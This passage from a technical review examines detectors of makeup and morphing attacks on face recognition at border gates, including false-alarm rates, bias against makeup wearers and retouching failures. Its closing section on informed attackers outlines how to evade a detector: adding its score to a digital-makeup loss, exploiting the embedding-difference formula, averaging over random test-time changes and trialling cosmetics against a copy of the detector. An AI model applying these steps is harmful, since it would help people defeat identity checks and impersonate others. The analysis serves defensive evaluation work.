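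The first detector in the table responds to any makeup. It flags 93% of made-up faces and 7% of bare ones, rates based on a simple reading of the AIM result. The other two use the error rates reported for the patch-based detector on its own collection and the differential detector on MIFS. The example assumes those rates would hold at the gate.

| Detector | Attackers flagged | Honest travellers flagged | Flags per attacker caught |
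|---|---|---|---|
| Any makeup | 9.3 | 32,799 | about 3,500 |
| Patch-based | 9.3 | 11,099 | about 1,200 |
| Differential | 9.9 | 700 | about 70 |

Under these assumptions, staff using the first detector would have to check a third of all travellers. About 85% of its false alarms would fall on people wearing makeup, who are only 30% of travellers, and most of these people would probably be women. The recognisers in the 2021 tests were much more tolerant of everyday makeup.

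The operator could adjust the differential detector to raise fewer alarms. On MIFS, it flagged only 0.36% of genuine attempts at a setting that missed 5% of attacks. At the gate, this would mean about 360 false alarms and roughly 40 flags per attacker caught. If only one traveller in a million were an attacker, even this setting would produce nearly 4,000 flags for each one caught.

Retouched photographs can cause a worse problem for morph detectors. When Concas and colleagues applied their strongest smoothing to genuine photographs but left the morphs unedited, the VGG19 detector's AUC fell to 0.9%. The detector therefore rated the genuine photograph as more suspicious than the morph in about 99 out of 100 pairs, and changing the threshold cannot correct that order.

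Concas and colleagues call the false alarms "expected and desirable" because a filter is itself a manipulation. A passport office that bans retouching might agree, but it would still need another way to tell a smoothed portrait from a blend of two people's faces, because the two should have very different consequences for the applicant.

### Attackers who know about the defence

None of these studies tested a makeup detector against someone trying to evade both the recogniser and the detector. The women in MIFS made their videos before the differential detector existed, and the artists in AIM were trying to make people look old. Fatima and colleagues used a fixed list of edits and did not optimise them against the finished detector. In the 2025 competition, the organisers built the gradient attacks on a separate ArcFace model, without access to the entrants' systems.

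*Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) is the closest to such a test. Diffusion models can remove adversarial noise, so an attacker who edits a portrait with one may lose part of the attack. The method weakens this effect inside the attacker's own image generator, but the paper does not show that the finished image would survive a separate purifier run by the recogniser's operator.

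Digital makeup would be the easiest kind to adapt. Its software already minimises a sum of losses, so an attacker could add one for the detector's score. Differential detection has a particular weakness here, because the loss used for impersonation already brings the two embeddings together. If both embeddings have length 1, the length of their difference is

‖d‖ = √(2 − 2·cos(a, b))

At a similarity of 0.30, the difference has a length of 1.18, which is large enough for the detector to use. At 0.90 the length is 0.45, and it approaches 0 as the similarity approaches 1. An attacker who pushed the similarity well past the match threshold could therefore make the pair look more genuine to the detector as well. The operator could make this harder by using different networks for recognition and detection, because the attack would then have to work on both.

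Random changes at test time, such as those Fatima and colleagues use, are also weak protection against an informed attacker. The attacker can average the loss over many random versions of the image, as designers of worn makeup do for changes in light and pose. Someone wearing real cosmetics has much less control over the result, but could still photograph several designs and test each on a copy of the detector before approaching the camera.
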